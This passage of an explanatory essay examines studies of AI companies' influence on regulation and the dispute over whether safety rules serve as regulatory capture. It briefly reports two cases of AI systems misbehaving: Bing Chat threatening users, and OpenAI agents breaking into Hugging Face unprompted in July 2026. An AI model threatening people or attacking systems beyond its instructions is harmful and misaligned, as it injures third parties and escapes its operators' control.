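The cases are not a fair sample of attempts at influence. Reporters learned about the May call because it wrecked a planned ceremony. Suppose executives made 20 calls to Trump about AI policy and three changed a decision. If newspapers reported those three and only two of the others, readers would see a success rate of 60% instead of 15%. News coverage can also miss successes, since an executive who quietly gets one sentence removed from a draft may never appear in the news.

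Better records exist for some of these decisions, but researchers can't see them yet. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request a president's papers starting five years after he leaves office, though he can restrict some, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. For Trump's second term, requests can begin in January 2034. The papers should include drafts of the May order, but a call to a personal phone may have left no official record.

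## Expert interviews, document studies and the dispute over safety rules

Until the presidential papers open, researchers can interview people who have watched AI companies at work in politics, or they can study news reports. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 news articles for signs of capture. Both sides of the dispute over AI safety rules can find support in the results.

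### Whom the interviewers asked

Kevin Wei, the lead author, held the interviews online in January and February 2024. He found experts through their employers, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and personal referrals. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. The other four were with Europeans. One of the 17 interviews was with a group, so he spoke to more than 17 people.

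Wei did not contact anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. That probably made the experts franker about the industry, but it also meant that none of them could describe a company's aims from the inside. The interviews were anonymous, so readers can't check the experts' stories or their interests.

Wei showed the experts a prepared table of ways an industry can influence policy, then asked which mattered most and whether any were missing. The table made the interviews easier to compare, but it may also have suggested answers the experts would not otherwise have given.

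### What the experts feared

The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, but only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had.

Their main fear was that rules would be weak or absent. A law might, for instance, exempt particular companies, or place duties on the businesses that use a model instead of the company that built it. Some experts also expected poor enforcement. One recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said that such violations could go on for years because officials didn't understand the technology.

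Only three experts discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. The other thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

### How the channels work

Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. Experts said that companies tell officials regulation would let China win, or publish their own safety policies before any law exists, as Anthropic did in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some experts feared that such documents would become the template for regulation. The former congressional staffer said that companies also like to argue about technical details, where they have far more data than anyone else, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.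 Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting isn't always harmful, since a voluntary policy may be a good one.

Advocacy, which came up in 13 interviews, includes private meetings, dinners and panel discussions. One expert said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. Another pointed out that 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Trade associations can also make one company's preference look like the view of a whole industry, which governments tend to defer to.

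Ten experts named academic capture, which means industry influence over the researchers whom policymakers consult. Few universities can afford the computing power needed to study large models, so academics work with companies that have it and choose projects that interest those companies. A company can also fund people who already agree with it, much as lobbyists help friendly legislators. One expert recalled a conference on fairness in computing where they asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

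Information management, which nine experts mentioned, means withholding facts or releasing only convenient ones. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies also show officials their most responsible uses of AI, which makes legislation seem less necessary.

Seven experts mentioned status. Politicians may want to be seen with what one expert called "the cool tech CEO". Seven experts mentioned the media. Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host events with news organisations, but both congressional interviewees said some outlets are very hostile to technology companies. Only one expert mentioned information overload, the tactic at the centre of Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture. This fits a later finding by Tran and colleagues that business comments on AI rules cite fewer sources than most other comments.

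### Remedies, and what has changed since 2024

Wei and colleagues mainly recommend strengthening expertise outside the industry, with more money and technical staff for civil society and government, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and independent funding for universities and auditors. They also suggest stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, disclosure of lobbyists' dinners and gifts, and a role for public-interest groups before a bill is drafted. One expert said this early stage may be the most important because the first draft frames everything that follows.

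Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would do much. Many also saw no practical way to stop officials from being impressed by famous executives. Other remedies have drawbacks, since limits on changing jobs can leave a government short of people who understand AI, and wider consultation takes time. The paper calls its proposals preliminary.

The interviews predate the events of 2025 and 2026, and parts of them now look dated. Four experts considered donations an important channel, but Leading the Future did not exist then, and the answer would probably be different today. OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion in 2025 weakens the argument that developers have no business to protect. None of the experts thought that companies were trying to shape the institutions that would regulate them, but two years later Demis Hassabis was promoting an industry-funded regulator. The experts' worry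 that auditors might depend too much on the companies they examine has become more pressing, because each signatory of the White House Accord hires its own auditors.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues began with a group of seven experts, who met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. The team combined notes from those meetings with earlier research on capture, including studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and drew up a list of mechanisms. They tried the list on 25 articles, revised it, applied it to another 75 and revised it again. The final version has 27 mechanisms in five groups:

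- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door;
- market influence, such as using a dominant position to set standards;
- elusion of law, which ranges from a strained reading of a statute to bribery;
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks.

The 25 articles were a random sample from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. For the other 75, the team searched Google News for stories about AI policy published around the time of the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. From the 24,629 results, the team kept only Reuters articles with certain words in the title, such as "OpenAI", "Musk" or "antitrust", which left 683. They chose Reuters because a study of news sources had rated it highly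 for reliability. They then picked 181 of the articles by hand and sampled 75 of those, spread across the three periods.

Two members of the team read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. Some of the disagreements were mistakes, while others reflected ambiguity. For example, a company that infringes copyright but insists that it has obeyed the law may be disregarding the law, misinterpreting it, or both.

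The coders then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it doesn't show that another pair would reach the same answers. The low initial agreement is a reason to trust the broad pattern more than the exact counts.

The team recorded 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Attempts to influence knowledge and debate were the most common, appearing in 55 articles. Disregard for existing laws and contentious interpretations of them came second, mostly in disputes over antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. The argument that most often accompanied this conduct was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

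### Why news coverage is a poor measure of conduct

Coders found lobbying in ten of the 25 articles from the researchers' forum (40%), but in only two of the 75 from Reuters (3%). The list of mechanisms was almost the same both times, so most of the difference must come from the choice of articles. The rate across all 100 articles was 12%. With 50 articles from each source and the same rates of lobbying, it would have been about 21%, and neither figure estimates how often companies lobby.

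News agencies mostly report public events such as lawsuits, fines and speeches, so a count based on their articles misses most private meetings, just as the case studies miss private phone calls. Keeping articles with "antitrust" in the title probably also increased the share about companies in legal trouble.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. Companies may have become bolder, but Trump had also just returned to office, and reporters had different stories to cover. Industry influence over the press could instead make the count too low. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of The New York Times' AI coverage in which technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations and civil society 6%.

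The paper acknowledges most of this. It calls itself descriptive and says it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a rule. Its conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an "emergency" therefore goes further than its data. Some of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use. A company that infringes copyright may be breaking the law without influencing any regulator, and a minister who repeats an industry argument may simply agree with it.

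### Company ties in AI research

Companies can also influence policy through the research that officials read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. It also cites a study in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

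Companies also decide which of their failures outsiders get to study. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from it.

The paper's most specific example is a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others included co-founders of World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and had written in a personal capacity, but it did not name the companies.

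Readers should have been told this, because an AI company may benefit if governments wait for more evidence. But the omission doesn't show that the argument is wrong or that the five authors were insincere. Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other 12. The article also supported incident reporting and monitoring, although it didn't say what regulators should do about either.

Casper and colleagues object more strongly to the argument itself, because a government that won't regulate until it has evidence may wait indefinitely if companies hold most of that evidence. They would start by requiring companies to document and disclose what they know, which would produce the evidence that later decisions need. Governor Gavin Newsom argued that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 state bill on the most advanced AI models.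 Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies, but they accept that people make such calls for many reasons.

Policymakers may pick the research that suits them even when no company has paid for it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main American parties. Only 5% of the scientific papers these groups cited were cited by both sides.

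### The accusation that safety rules are capture

Some critics suspect that executives who ask for regulation want to burden their competitors. Vice President JD Vance expressed this suspicion in his "Trojan horse" remark, as did Andrew Ferguson when he warned about a "moat". If a rule cost every developer $5 million a year, for example, OpenAI would have paid about 0.04% of its 2025 revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have paid half. The former congressional staffer told Wei that a large company might also want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors would have to spend more.

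*Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may instead expose it to regulatory capture. It cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, which explains that the industry is especially susceptible because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions are true of frontier AI, and they might lead officials to defer to the industry. But they would help a company weaken a rule as much as keep competitors out, so they don't show which of these the industry wants.

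The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the older theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from a story in which Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the ban because it closed the legal shops. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this view, they can be entirely sincere and still help a company that cares only about profit.

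Other critics think that talk of safety leads to weaker regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety tests and similar techniques to steer governments from binding law towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They quote Dario Amodei's response to SB 1047, in which he called the "nascency" of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that testing was still "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. If lawmakers accept this reasoning, they will wait for better tests, and the companies developing those tests will become the experts on what the law should require.

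Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that the concerns are invented. A test can find a dangerous flaw and also give a company a reason to ask for a delay. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P. worries more about reputation and argues that the word "safety" can make exploitative systems look respectable.

The two accusations imply different behaviour. A company that wants to shut out smaller competitors should ask for strict rules that they can't afford to follow, while one that wants to avoid oversight should ask for voluntary rules or none. A company could pursue both aims by seeking licences for newcomers and self-regulation for itself, but critics would need to show which of these policies it had asked for.

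### The case for taking the warnings seriously

Defenders of safety rules reply that the risks are real no matter who warns about them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The attack makes it harder to dismiss the whole subject as a marketing strategy, though it doesn't prove that any particular law would help.

Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. The EU applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with the most computing power, and SB 1047 would have covered only a narrow class of models from the largest developers. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the EU's threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company that wanted to burden smaller competitors would have had reason to ask for a lower threshold.

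Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn’t* notes that a threshold based on training cost could miss cheaper models that are still dangerous. Suppose a law covers models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a $100 million model for $12.5 million and escape the law. Legislators could update the threshold or base the rule on tests of what models can do, but either change might cover smaller companies and revive the worry about competition.

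The industry's history also counts against the moat theory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors, although large ones have often exploited existing rules. The paper still opposes a central AI regulator, partly because groups other than AI companies might capture it. Lawyers, health-care companies, universities and media companies could press it to hold back AI that threatens their income, which would harm the AI companies.

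The fight over SB 1047 offers evidence for both sides. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the technology industry had welcomed government work on AI safety while industry experts led it, but fought hard against the bill's modest requirements for documentation and review. This suggests that much of the industry's enthusiasm for regulation was shallow, and that companies cared more about avoiding rules than about using them to hold back competitors. But because the bill applied only to the largest developers, the fight is weak evidence of how they would treat a rule that also covered their smaller competitors.

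Defenders also say that most of the industry's money has gone to opposing binding rules. That was probably true when Wei did his interviews, since the congressional staffer told him that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. The claim is harder to establish for 2026, because lobbying reports omit companies' positions and Public First, by its own account, outspent Leading the Future in that year's elections.

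### How to tell sincere support from self-serving support

A company's private requests reveal more about its leaders' motives than its public statements do, especially when a rule would cost the company more than it would cost rivals. Suppose a bill requires outside safety tests that would cost a large developer $50 million a year, but exempts small companies. If the developer's leaders mainly want safer AI, they would probably defend both the tests and the exemption in private, even though weaker tests would save the company money. If they mainly want an advantage, they would probably try to weaken the tests for their own company or extend them to smaller competitors.

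This evidence would have to come from proposed amendments, emails and notes of meetings. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so an endorsement in a blog post is weak evidence either way.

Even private requests can mislead researchers about a company's motives, since a sincere executive may oppose a badly written bill and a calculating one may accept an expensive rule because it impresses customers or helps to recruit staff. Researchers would therefore need to follow a company across several bills. It would help to check whether its position changed with its place in the market, because a general slowdown favours whoever is already ahead. A company would be more believable if it supported the same limits when it was behind as when it was leading.

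Anthropic's public record is mixed by this standard. It warned against prescriptive rules in 2024, then helped to pass state laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. It had already published such procedures voluntarily, so complying may have required little change, which would fit the former staffer's theory. But Amodei has also asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. That power could stop Anthropic's own products and goes well beyond the company's existing practice. The company's private comments on these bills would be better evidence than either of these public positions.

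Knowing a company's motives would not settle whether a safety rule is capture, because a selfish company can support a rule that prevents a disaster. Researchers would have to examine what the rule did. If outside testers found serious flaws and developers fixed them before release, the public would have benefited. If the tests found little while small developers left the market because of the cost, the critics would have a much stronger case.
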